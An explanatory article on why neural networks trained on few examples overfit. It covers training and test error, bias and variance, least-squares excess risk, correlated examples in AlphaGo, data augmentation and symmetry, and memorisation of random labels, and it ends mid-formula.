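# Why small training sets make neural networks overfit, and whether augmenting the inputs helps

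## What do overfitting, generalisation and augmentation mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with a collection of examples, called the training set, each pairing an input with its correct answer, called a label.

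Generalisation is a network's success on inputs from outside its training set. A network overfits when it fits features of its training examples that do not hold in new data, and so predicts new cases worse than it could. The risk is greatest when examples are scarce. Data augmentation, a common remedy, enlarges the training set with altered copies of its inputs, such as mirrored photographs.

### Training

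Training needs a measure of error on a single example, the loss. For numerical answers a usual choice is the squared difference between output and label. Averaging the loss over the training set gives one number, the training error, which depends only on the weights. The gradient of that number is the list of its slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the error rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, give the rule in the standard form:

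new w = w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and its output is w times the input. Suppose the input is 2, the label is 6 and the weight starts at 1. The output is 2, so the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16, and the slope of the loss with respect to w is −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 2.6, the output to 5.2 and the loss to 0.64. A few more steps bring the weight very close to 3. Training a real network adjusts millions or billions of weights at once in the same way.

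Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would be slow, so practitioners usually draw a small random batch of examples, take a step using the gradient on that batch, and draw the next one. One full pass through the training set is an epoch. With 1,000 examples and batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps. When the training set is small, each epoch has few steps, so training usually repeats the same examples for many epochs.

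### Error on the sample, error on new data

The training error is an average over the m examples at hand. What anyone wants from the network is a low error on cases still to come. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, define the two quantities side by side, as the empirical risk and the true risk:

empirical risk = (1/m) · [ℓ(w, z₁) + … + ℓ(w, zₘ)]

true risk = E[ℓ(w, Z)]

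Each z is an input with its label, ℓ is the loss, and E is the expected value over a fresh example Z from the same source. The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the empirical risk.

Gradient descent can only work on the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training sample. The true risk is the average loss over everything the source could produce, weighted by how often it produces it. Nobody knows those frequencies, so we can't compute the true risk or its gradient and have to estimate them from the sample. For weights fixed in advance, the empirical risk equals the true risk on average. But training picks the weights because they do well on this sample, so their empirical risk is usually lower than their true risk.

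This is why error is measured on a test set, which consists of separate examples from the same source that play no part in training. Even the test error is only an estimate of the true risk. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare calls the true risk the population risk and distinguishes it from the error on a test sample of, say, 10,000 images. If a classifier's true error rate is 10%, a test on 10,000 images will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points, and a test on 100 images by about 3. People with little data therefore also cannot measure overfitting very precisely.

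A lookup table shows how much training error and error on new inputs can differ. It stores every training input with its label and, given an input, searches for an exact match. Its training error is zero, provided no input appears twice with different labels. For an input that is not in the table, it can do no better than random guessing, as the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* points out. On a balanced yes-or-no question, that means 0% error in training and about 50% on new inputs. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter built this way. It stores every e-mail a user has marked as spam and checks whether each new e-mail matches one of them, so a spammer can get past it by changing one word.

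A lookup table can work well when there are few possible inputs, because it eventually fills up. There are only 19,683 ways to fill a three-by-three grid with noughts, crosses and blanks. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions, so a table of images stays almost entirely empty however long one collects them. A lookup table works purely by memorisation, which means getting an example right by storing something specific to it rather than by using a rule that also covers other examples. Neural networks are not lookup tables, but they have more than enough capacity to act like them, and can fit even randomly assigned labels.

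### Reading the two curves

People detect overfitting by plotting training and test error as training goes on. According to Oregon State University's *Basic Machine Learning Concepts*, the training error typically keeps falling, while the test error falls at first and then starts to rise. Until the test error starts to rise, most of what the network learns also holds for new data, but after that, further improvement on the training set increases its error on new data.

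The same pattern appears when the model grows but the training time stays the same. Boston University's *Generalization* fits polynomials of rising degree to noisy points from a sine curve. Each extra degree lets the curve bend once more and pass closer to the points, until the training error reaches zero. The error on fresh points is lowest at degree three, after which the extra bends follow the noise.

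The loss curve of a language model in a recent study has the same shape. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) for 100 epochs on only 75 million tokens of web text. That is about a fortieth of the usual rule of thumb for a model of that size. The loss on held-out text reached its minimum, 4.015, at epoch 16 and rose over the remaining 84 epochs. Even at its best the model was weak, since a loss of 4.015 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 55 equally likely tokens.

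If training stops at the epoch with the lowest error on a set of held-out examples, that error underestimates the error on new data, for the same reason that the training error does. Careful practitioners therefore use a third set, the validation set, to make every choice during development, such as the number of epochs, the learning rate or the size of the network, and leave the test set untouched until the end. Validation error also fluctuates from one epoch to the next, so a single bad epoch is poor evidence that the error has started a lasting rise. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* gives the common "patience" rule, which is to stop once the validation error has not improved by more than some small amount for a set number of epochs.

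Holding out examples leaves fewer to train on, which is a problem when data is scarce. Cross-validation reduces this by dividing the data into, say, five parts, training five times with a different part held out each time, and averaging the five results.

Dive into Deep Learning calls any model with a large generalisation gap "overfit". This usage is common, but the gap can mislead. If one network has 0% training error and 8% test error, and another has 12% and 13%, the first has a far larger gap but is still the better choice for making predictions. The overfitting that matters is test error that is higher than it needs to be, and the gap is only a symptom. Zero training error doesn't prove overfitting either, because a model can fit every training example exactly and still make sensible predictions on new inputs.

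### Augmentation

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the inputs, usually with the original label kept. Three examples show how different the alterations can be.

- **A mirrored photograph.** Software swaps left and right in a picture of a cat and keeps the label "cat".
- **An input with noise added.** Software adds a small random number to each pixel. The counterpart for text is to replace some tokens with random ones while still asking for the original text as the answer.
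- **A sentence read backwards.** A language model ordinarily receives "the cat sat" and has to predict "down". In the reversed version it receives "down sat cat" and has to predict "the".

The backwards sentence fits the definition of augmentation only loosely, because the answer changes along with the input. Chen and colleagues handle this by starting every training sequence with a marker that gives the reading direction. They don't reverse sequences when they evaluate the model, so it only has to predict forwards.

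Few people store the altered copies. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, write out the usual procedure: at each step the program draws a batch, draws a random alteration for each example in it, and computes the gradient on the altered versions. With mirroring, each image has an even chance of arriving flipped. Over many steps this amounts to gradient descent on an averaged loss. If x is the image, y its label and mx the mirror image, the loss for that one example becomes

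½ · ℓ(w, (x, y)) + ½ · ℓ(w, (mx, y))

The network does well on this only if it gets both versions right.

The same three authors distinguish adding noise from mirroring, although both are called augmentation. Mirroring a whole collection of photographs may leave its overall statistics unchanged. Adding independent noise always changes them, because it makes the inputs more spread out. If a pixel's brightness has variance v and the noise has variance s, the noisy pixel has variance v + s. Noise works by smoothing the function the network learns, whereas mirroring relies on a symmetry.

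### Orbits, invariance and equivariance

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property of a thing unchanged. For example, a mirrored photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. Symmetries form groups. In a group, doing one transformation after another gives a transformation that is also in the group, and the way a chain of transformations is bracketed doesn't change the result. The group also contains a transformation that does nothing and, for every transformation, one that undoes it.

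The smallest group that includes a change to the image has two members, "leave as is" and "mirror". It meets the conditions because mirroring twice restores the original. Cropping belongs to no such group because no transformation can recover the discarded pixels.

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. A photograph's orbit under the mirror group is the photograph and its reflection, or just the photograph if the two are identical. An orbit under quarter turns has up to four members, as in Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein's example of the Mona Lisa and its three rotated copies.

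Invariance and equivariance are properties of functions, including neural networks. If an image is a single row of three pixels with brightness (3, 7, 1), its mirror image is (1, 7, 3).

- The total brightness is 11 for both. A function f with f(mx) = f(x) is **invariant**.
- Marking every pixel brighter than 2 gives (1, 1, 0) for the original and (0, 1, 1) for the mirror image. The output has changed, but only by being mirrored too. A function with f(mx) = m f(x) is **equivariant**.
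- The brightness of the leftmost pixel is 3 for the original and 1 for the mirror image, so this function is neither.

Whether a network should be invariant or equivariant depends on the task. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives classification as the standard case for invariance, since a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the image. For equivariance it gives segmentation, where the network marks which pixels belong to which object, so the marks have to move with the object. Augmentation encourages the desired property but doesn't guarantee it, while some architectures build it in exactly.

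### Same label, or equally likely?

Mirroring the training images involves two assumptions. The first is that a mirrored image has the same label as the original. The second, called distributional symmetry, is that the mirrored image is as likely to appear in the data as the original. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) call the first assumption explicit and the second implicit, and note that theoretical results on the benefits of augmentation almost always rely on the second.

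The usual formal definition makes the difference easier to miss. Bouyahia and colleagues call a distribution invariant if applying a transformation m to the inputs while keeping the labels leaves every probability unchanged, p(x, y) = p(mx, y). The probability of an input and label together is the probability of the input times the probability of the label given the input, so the equation holds for mirroring only if mirroring changes neither factor. Mirroring can change one factor without changing the other.

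Mirroring pictures of hands breaks only the label assumption. A mirrored left hand looks like a right hand, and Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, observe that the two occur about equally often in pictures. If mirrored copies kept their original labels, a network trained to tell left hands from right would learn from wrong labels, even though the images are ordinary. Mirroring road signs carries the same danger. *Geometric Deep Learning* contrasts them with microscope slides of tissue, which a technician may well insert either way up.

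The opposite failure is harder to notice because the labels are still correct. A mirrored photograph of a man in a printed T-shirt still shows a man, but the lettering runs backwards, which rarely happens in real photographs. Lin and colleagues measured how common such cues are by training networks to tell original photographs from flipped ones. If the two were equally likely, no classifier could beat 50% accuracy. On Instagram pictures of people, accuracy reached 92%. Part of that came from traces of image compression near the edges, and cropping the pictures at random reduced it to 80%. Accuracy was still 74% after photographs containing text were also removed, partly because shirts button on one side and people tend to wear watches on their left wrists. The same networks reached only 55% to 59% on general photographs from Flickr, so the size of the asymmetry depends a good deal on the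 collection, or at least on how well the cues carry over to it.

Lawrence and colleagues turn this idea into a test for any group. They leave half of a dataset alone, apply a randomly chosen member of the group to each item in the other half, and train a classifier to tell the halves apart. Their scores are not comparable with those of Lin and colleagues because, under the mirror group, half of the "transformed" items stay unchanged, so the classifier can score at most 75% even on a completely one-sided dataset.

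Some cases are hard to classify, such as a handwritten 6 that looks like a 9 when turned upside down. Bouyahia and colleagues count this as a change of label. Lawrence and colleagues argue that an upside-down 6 is still a 6, slightly different in shape from a true 9, and that it is just rare. Either way, a network trained on digits at every angle can no longer rely on orientation, the easiest way to tell the two apart. This is one of several ways in which a badly chosen symmetry can do harm.

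Reversed text is at the far end of the scale. Reversing a sentence twice restores it, so reversal gives the same two-member group as mirroring, but "down sat cat the" practically never occurs in English. The direction marker therefore matters because it lets the network treat backward text as a separate task, without having to predict such sentences in ordinary text.

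## Why do few examples lead a network to fit accidents of the sample?

Suppose a network has to learn to tell cats from dogs using ten labelled photographs. Each photograph has thousands of properties unrelated to the animal, such as a bright top left corner or a mostly green background. If a fair coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 such properties is present in each photograph, the chance that a particular property matches all ten labels is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. On average, about one of the 1,000 will therefore predict the training labels perfectly, but it will be right only half the time on new photographs. With 20 training photographs, the chance that any of the 1,000 matches every label is only about 1 in 1,000.

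Nothing in the ten photographs distinguishes a property that matches the labels by chance from a real one, such as the shape of the ears. A model that can use only a few properties will probably miss the chance match, but a flexible model can use all the properties and their combinations.

### Chance correlation

Most accidental matches between a feature and the label are partial. The usual measure of their strength is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Its true value is 0 for two unrelated quantities, but in a sample of n examples, the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.14 for 50 examples and 0.01 for 10,000.

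Gradient descent responds to a chance correlation as it does to a real one. Suppose a linear model predicts with a weighted sum of the features, and all its weights start at zero. The slope of the mean squared training error with respect to one weight is then −2 times the training-set average of the feature times the label. If features and labels are centred on zero, that average is the sample correlation, up to scale. The first step therefore moves each weight according to its feature's correlation with the label in the sample, whatever the true correlation is.

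With many features, the largest chance correlation is much bigger than the typical one. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, simulated 60 examples of 800 mutually independent variables, and then of 6,400, and recorded the largest correlation between the first variable and any other. By standard formulas, its typical value is about 0.42 for 800 variables and 0.48 for 6,400, compared with 0.13 for a single pair. They also looked for the four variables whose weighted sum came closest to the first. With 6,400 variables, the best sum was practically indistinguishable from the first variable. If the first variable were the activity of a gene that causes a disease, four irrelevant genes would predict the disease about as well.

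Irrelevant features also do harm when there are many of them, even if the useful ones are strong. In another simulation, Fan and colleagues drew 100 examples from each of two classes that differed in only 10 of 1,000 features. The classes were easy to tell apart in a plot built from two features, and still distinguishable with 40. With 200, the accumulated noise outweighed the signal, although the plot still included all ten useful features.

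Real data can have far more variables per example than these simulations. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) took gene activity measurements from 90 people and predicted the activity of one gene, CHRNA6, from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method picked 25 of these, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual ones. Their paper, *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, argues that this fit should be compared with the best that 25 irrelevant variables, chosen from equally many, could achieve by chance. With 90 people and 47,292 independent columns of pure noise, picking 25 columns one at a time, always taking the one that best matches what is still unexplained, would typically produce a correlation above 0.99. The 0.92 alone is therefore no evidence that the 25 genes are related to CHRNA6.

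### Bias and variance

With 90 other people, the selection method would probably have picked many different genes, because different measurements would have matched by chance. Statisticians quantify this instability by imagining many training sets of the same size from the same source, with a model trained on each. For any one input, the bias is the difference between the models' average prediction and the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from that average prediction.

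Suppose the true value is 10, and three training sets lead to predictions of 7, 12 and 14. Their average is 11, so the bias is 1. Their squared distances from 11 are 16, 1 and 9, which gives a variance of 8.67. The squared errors measured from the true value are 9, 4 and 16, with an average of 9.67, which is exactly the squared bias plus the variance. This always holds for squared error:

expected test error = noise + bias² + variance

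The noise is the part of the label that no function of the inputs could predict.

In the earlier example of polynomials fitted to noisy points from a sine curve, a straight line would have a large bias, and a polynomial with many bends would have a large variance. Fitting accidents of the sample adds variance because they differ from one sample to the next.

In practice, researchers have only one training set, so they have to approximate the imaginary collection. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. They split the training images into random halves, trained a network on each half and compared their outputs on the same test images. They repeated this with three different splits.

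### Least squares with 50 inputs

The variance can be calculated exactly for a simple enough model. Suppose each example has 50 inputs, each drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and its label is a weighted sum of those inputs plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The model is also a weighted sum, so it has the right form and only its 50 weights need to be estimated. Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest training error.

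Even a predictor with the true weights has an expected squared error of 1, because of the noise. The excess risk is the expected test error above that of the best possible predictor. With d inputs and n examples, where n is greater than d + 1, it is

excess risk = d / (n − d − 1)

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a three-line proof. In it, X is the table of training inputs, with n rows and d columns, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs.

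1. For given inputs, the errors in the estimated weights average zero, and their covariance matrix is (XᵀX)⁻¹.
2. The resulting error on a new input has an expected square equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹.
3. For Gaussian inputs, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over all possible samples is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). Σ cancels, which leaves the trace of a d-by-d identity matrix, d, divided by n − d − 1.

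The expected training error is 1 − d/n, a formula that *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) uses to compare training and test error.

| Examples (n) | Training error | Test error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.04 | 51 | 50 |
| 60 | 0.17 | 6.56 | 5.56 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
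| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.053 | 0.053 |

At n = 60, the training error is a sixth of the noise variance, so the model has fitted five sixths of the noise. It would fit the same fraction of the variance if the labels were pure noise. Its error on new data is 6.56, and always predicting the average label would do better unless the true weighted sum had a variance above 5.56.

Patil and colleagues point out that the excess risk is entirely variance. The bias is zero because least squares recovers the true weights when averaged over training sets. The formula contains neither the true weights nor the correlations among the inputs. If 40 of the 50 true weights were zero, the excess risk would be the same, because the model would still have to estimate all 50. The excess risk depends on the number of weights to estimate relative to the number of examples, so a symmetry that reduces the number of weights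 can help.

### Why the error explodes as n falls towards d

A linear model with two inputs and two training examples is enough to show the cause. Suppose the true value is the sum of the two inputs, and the training examples are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), with true values of 2 and 2.1. Noise adds 0.5 to the first value and subtracts 0.5 from the second, so the labels are 2.5 and 1.6. The only weights that fit both labels are 11.5 and −9, although the true weights are 1 and 1. For a new input of (1, −1), the model predicts 20.5, but the true value is 0.

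The first input is the same in both examples, so only the second weight can produce the difference between their labels. The second input differs by only 0.1, so fitting both labels means dividing their difference by 0.1, which multiplies any noise in it by ten. Adding a third example with inputs (1, −1) and label 0 brings the least-squares weights to 1.01 and 0.98, because the second input now varies enough that noise in the labels affects its weight less.

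With 50 inputs, the same thing happens to combinations of inputs. When the sample has barely more than 50 examples, some combination usually hardly varies across it, so the noise largely determines that combination's weight. Nakkiran (2019) explains in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* why a random sample with about as many examples as inputs has this flaw. Once the examples cover all directions but one, a new example lies mostly in those directions and has only a small component in the missing one. The model can then fit the noise only with very large weights, far from the true ones.

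When examples are few, most of the excess error comes from testing on new inputs. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) divides the excess risk into two parts. If the model were tested on the training inputs again with fresh noise in the labels, its excess error would be d/n, which cannot exceed the noise variance. New inputs add (d/n) · (d + 1)/(n − d − 1), because they may vary a lot along the combination that was nearly constant in the sample. At n = 60 the two parts are 0.83 and 4.72, and at n = 1,000 they are 0.05 and 0.003.

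At n = 51 the denominator is zero and the expected excess risk is infinite. Any single sample of 51 still gives a finite error, but the worst samples give errors large enough to make the average infinite. With fewer than 50 examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly and the formula no longer applies. Additional data helps most when n is just above 51. Going from 60 examples to 200 divides the excess risk by about 17, while going from 200 to 1,000 divides it by about 6. Once n is much larger than d, the excess risk is close to d/n, so doubling the data roughly halves it.

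### What carries over to networks

Patil and colleagues give a theorem showing that, when n and d are both large, the same formula holds approximately for a broad class of input distributions, not just Gaussian ones. The basic mechanism also applies to nonlinear networks, because their gradients are averages over the sample too. Chance patterns in the sample therefore affect the weights, and the effect is stronger when the sample is small.

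In the linear model, d is both the number of inputs and the number of weights, but a network with a given number of inputs can have almost any number of weights. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) shows that in noisy regression tasks, a network's test error can peak twice as the training set grows, once when the number of examples is near the number of inputs and again when it is near the number of weights. Using a network's weight count as d in the formula doesn't work either, because many networks have far more weights than examples, which would make the predicted excess risk negative.

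Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) report in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* that both bias and variance fell as networks with one hidden layer became wider, even with a training set of only 100 handwritten digits. They also trained 100 networks at each of several widths on 80 noisy points from a sine curve, and the wider networks learned curves that were more alike. These results contradict the older view that more weights always mean more variance, which Stuart Geman and colleagues put in 1992 as "The price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Neal, Mittal and colleagues also went back to the 1992 experiments and found that the results for networks did not support this claim.

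Yang and colleagues found a slightly different pattern in their image classifiers, where bias fell steadily as width increased, while variance first rose and then fell. They note that some of the earlier plots by Neal and colleagues show the same rise and fall. Their estimate is also more reliable in one respect, because their training sets did not overlap, whereas Neal and colleagues resampled a single training set with replacement. Both results contradict the rule that more weights mean more variance.

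However, widening a network does not remove the effect of a small sample. Two networks trained on the same examples can differ because training starts from random weights, whereas least squares has only one solution for those examples when n is above d. Neal and colleagues separated the variance due to random starting weights from the variance due to the choice of training examples. On two sets of photographs, the variance due to starting weights fell with width, which accounted for the decline in total variance. The variance due to the choice of examples rose slowly, then levelled off, and was still present in the widest networks they tried.

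### The AlphaGo value network

All these calculations assume that the examples are independent. When they are not, their number can be very misleading. Google DeepMind found this when developing AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. AlphaGo's value network predicts the winner from a board position. The correct output is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so a network that always output 0 would have a mean squared error of 1.

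Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained the value network on complete games between strong human players on the KGS Go server. The 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games, or about 184 per game. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone, and all of them share one outcome. The network's mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set. Silver and colleagues concluded that it had memorised the outcomes of the games rather than learning to judge new positions.

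To remedy this, they generated more than 30 million new games. For each game, the program picked a random move number between 1 and 450. One network played both sides up to that point, the program made one random legal move, and a stronger network played out the rest. The training set included only the position just after the random move, along with the game's result. On this data, the value network's mean squared error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on the test set.

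The two collections had almost the same number of positions, but the second had nearly 200 times as many games. The training error rose from 0.19 to 0.226 because the network could no longer lower it by recognising games, while the test error fell by more than a third. The network overfit little even though training was long enough to go through the new positions about 53 times (50 million batches of 32).

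Part of the drop from 0.37 to 0.234 may reflect positions that were easier to judge, because human games and self-play games differ in style and each test set came from the same kind of game as its training set. The generalisation gap within each collection is better evidence, and it shrank from 0.18 for the human games to 0.008 for the self-play games.

### Effective sample size

A short calculation shows how little a long game can add. Suppose there are m measurements, each with variance v, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is v · (1 + (m − 1)r)/m. For independent measurements it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would carry as much information:

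effective sample size = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With m = 200 and r = 0.9, the effective sample size is about 1.1, so 200 positions from one game would be worth hardly more than one position. Adding more positions from the same game would not help much, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, however large m is. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 200 examples to an effective 9.6.

The value 0.9 is only an illustration. Real games don't have a single r, because neighbouring positions are far more alike than the opening and the endgame. The formula is exact only for averages, but it applies to chance correlation, which is the average of the feature times the noise in the label. For that average, r is the correlation between the examples' features multiplied by the correlation between their label noise. The positions in a Go game share one outcome, so the correlation between their label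 noise is close to 1, and r depends on how constant the feature is. If a feature changes unpredictably from move to move, 200 positions are worth nearly 200 independent examples, but if it stays the same throughout the game, as an unusual group of stones in one corner might, they are worth about one. These constant features are also the ones that identify the game and therefore its winner.

Correlated examples can also distort the test set. If someone shuffles all positions and sets a random tenth aside for testing, nearly every test position will have close neighbours from the same game in the training set. A network that has memorised the games will then appear to generalise. Positions therefore have to be split by game, just as medical scans have to be split by patient and video frames by video.

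### Altered copies are not new examples

The same reasoning applies to augmentation. Suppose each of the 60 training examples in the least-squares example appears ten times. The training set then has 600 rows, and the formula with n = 600 would give an excess risk of 0.09. But the average loss is the same function of the weights as before, so least squares chooses the same weights and the excess risk is still 5.56.

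Altered copies have new inputs, but they normally keep the original's label, including any error in it. If someone has labelled a photograph of a dog as a cat, mirroring it adds a second dog labelled as a cat. A Go position has eight versions under rotation and reflection, and Silver and colleagues used all eight to train the network that predicts human moves. Doing this for the 29.4 million positions with known winners would give 235 million positions, but still only 160,000 independent outcomes. Augmentation therefore can't average out label noise as new examples would. It does add the information that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes in a particular way. How much this helps depends on whether it is true and whether the network would otherwise have got it wrong.

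## How does a network come to memorise individual training points?

A network can learn a feature that happens to match the labels of several examples, but it can also fit a single example that has nothing in common with the others. The best-known demonstration is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on randomly chosen labels.

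### Training on random labels

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It assigned each training image a random class, kept that class fixed throughout training, and used the same training settings as for the true labels. Since nothing in an image predicts its random label, a network can reliably get the label right only by memorising it.

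| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three fully connected layers, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three fully connected layers, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

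After training on random labels, the networks did no better on test images than guessing, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. But they fitted the training set almost as well as they had with the correct labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks even fitted images made of random pixels, and started to fit these sooner than real photographs with random labels, possibly because random images differ more from one another than two photographs of cats do.

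The result undermined several explanations of why networks generalise. One approach in learning theory uses a measure of a model's flexibility to set an upper limit on the generalisation gap. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the best available model fits random labels of +1 and −1, on average. For a network that can fit any labels, it reaches its maximum of 1, and the limit is then too loose to rule anything out. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot explain why the same network generalises with true labels and fails with random ones. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, don't explain it either. With both in use, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels.

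A network can memorise a training sample with surprisingly few weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n different inputs of d numbers each.

1. Project the inputs onto a line so that each has its own position.
2. For each position, add a hidden unit whose output is zero up to the previous position and then rises in a straight line.
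3. Go from left to right and choose each unit's weight so that the total output equals the next label. Units further to the right are still at zero, so they cannot disturb the labels already fitted.

Suppose the positions are 1, 2 and 3, the labels are 1, 0 and 1, and the units start to rise at 0, 1 and 2. The weights are then 1, −2 and 2. At position 4 this network outputs 2, which is not one of the training labels. Zhang and colleagues cropped the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours. The construction needs 102,352 weights for these images, and their small Inception network had about 1.6 million.

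With true labels, training accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether a network has memorised an example or applied a rule that covers it. Under a definition that goes back to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, one measures memorisation by training many networks with the example and many without it, then comparing their average loss on it. The two averages will be close for a typical photograph of a cat but far apart for a randomly labelled photograph, because a network that has never seen the label can only guess it. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this definition to image generators.

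### Patterns first, exceptions later

Gradient descent has no separate procedure for exceptions. Each step follows the average of the examples' gradients, and Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, argues that this averaging determines what a network learns first. Suppose that for each of two examples, a and b, there are two equally good ways to change the weights, and that one of them is the same for both examples. The sum of the gradients is then

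(a's own direction) + 2 · (shared direction) + (b's own direction)

When two training examples have gradients in the same direction, the update in that direction is twice as large as it would be from one example alone. The difference grows with more examples. The sum of m gradients of equal length is m times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only √m times as long if they are all at right angles to one another. For a small step, the fall in the loss is proportional to the square of that length, so it is m times as large when the gradients point the same way as when they are at right angles.

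A small linear model can learn a common feature much faster than it memorises a single example. Suppose 500 of 1,000 training examples contain a feature that predicts their label, and one example has a wrong label that the model can fit only through a feature found nowhere else. Each feature has its own weight, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first feature has a weight of 500/1,000 in the average gradient and the second has 1/1,000, so each step removes 10% of the remaining error in the first feature's weight but only 0.02% in the second's. The first error halves in about 7 steps and the second in about 3,500.

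To test the idea on a real network, Chatterjee shuffled the labels of a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection. A network with one hidden layer eventually reached 100% training accuracy every time, but it learned the correctly labelled digits faster than the mislabelled ones. With a quarter or half of the labels shuffled, the correctly labelled digits at first accounted for most of the fall in the loss. Once the network had fitted them, most of the remaining fall came from the mislabelled digits.

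Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues had already found this order in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones and tracked accuracy on clean validation data. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. At the same stage, the boundaries between the predicted classes became far more intricate, so a change too small to see could alter the prediction for many more images.

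Arpit and colleagues also trained 100 networks for one epoch each, from different random starting weights. After that epoch, the networks almost always classified many real examples correctly and almost always classified others incorrectly. When the inputs were random noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues had suspected that networks rely on massive memorisation for real tasks too. Arpit and colleagues take their results as evidence against this, because all examples would be about equally hard for a network that only memorised.

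Whether an example is easy also depends on the rest of the training set. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that on ImageNet the gradients of examples learned early agree with each other more than those of examples learned late. That fits Chatterjee's account, although easy examples might also have larger gradients. If agreement makes examples easy, a small training set is harder to learn from because more of its examples have few others like them. A dog breed that appears in one of every 500 photographs will occur on average once in a training set of 500, and the network may have to memorise that photograph. In a training set of 50,000 the breed will occur about 100 times, which is enough for the network to learn a shared pattern.

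Early stopping can help a classifier because the network learns most of the shared patterns before it memorises many of the exceptions, but the gain varies. In the ImageNet runs of Zhang and colleagues with true labels and no regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% and ended at 59.80%. With weight decay alone, it peaked at 72.57% and ended at 67.18%. On CIFAR-10, they saw no benefit from early stopping. Both ImageNet peaks are slightly optimistic because Zhang and colleagues chose them by test accuracy.

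### Many ways to memorise the same labels

Two networks that fit the same random labels can learn different functions. If memorising meant giving each new image the label of the most similar training image, and all networks measured similarity in the same way, then networks that had memorised the same labels would also agree on new images. Attri and Guth (2026) tested this in *Memorization in image classification* with groups of 20 networks that differed in their random starting weights.

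With the true CIFAR-10 labels, the 20 networks made similar predictions on test images. With random labels, they came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but they disagreed more and more on test images as training went on, even as each became more confident. Across different starting weights, the predicted class of a test image was spread evenly over the ten classes. The random labels therefore determine such a network's predictions on the training images, while its starting weights largely determine its predictions on other images. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had earlier described networks as having "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

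### How long memorising takes

Attri and Guth also varied the size of the training set. One might expect each random label to need the same number of presentations however many other images there are, or more if the images compete for space in the weights. In their experiment the number fell. The number of epochs a network needed to fit 95% of the training labels followed the formula

epochs = a + b/n

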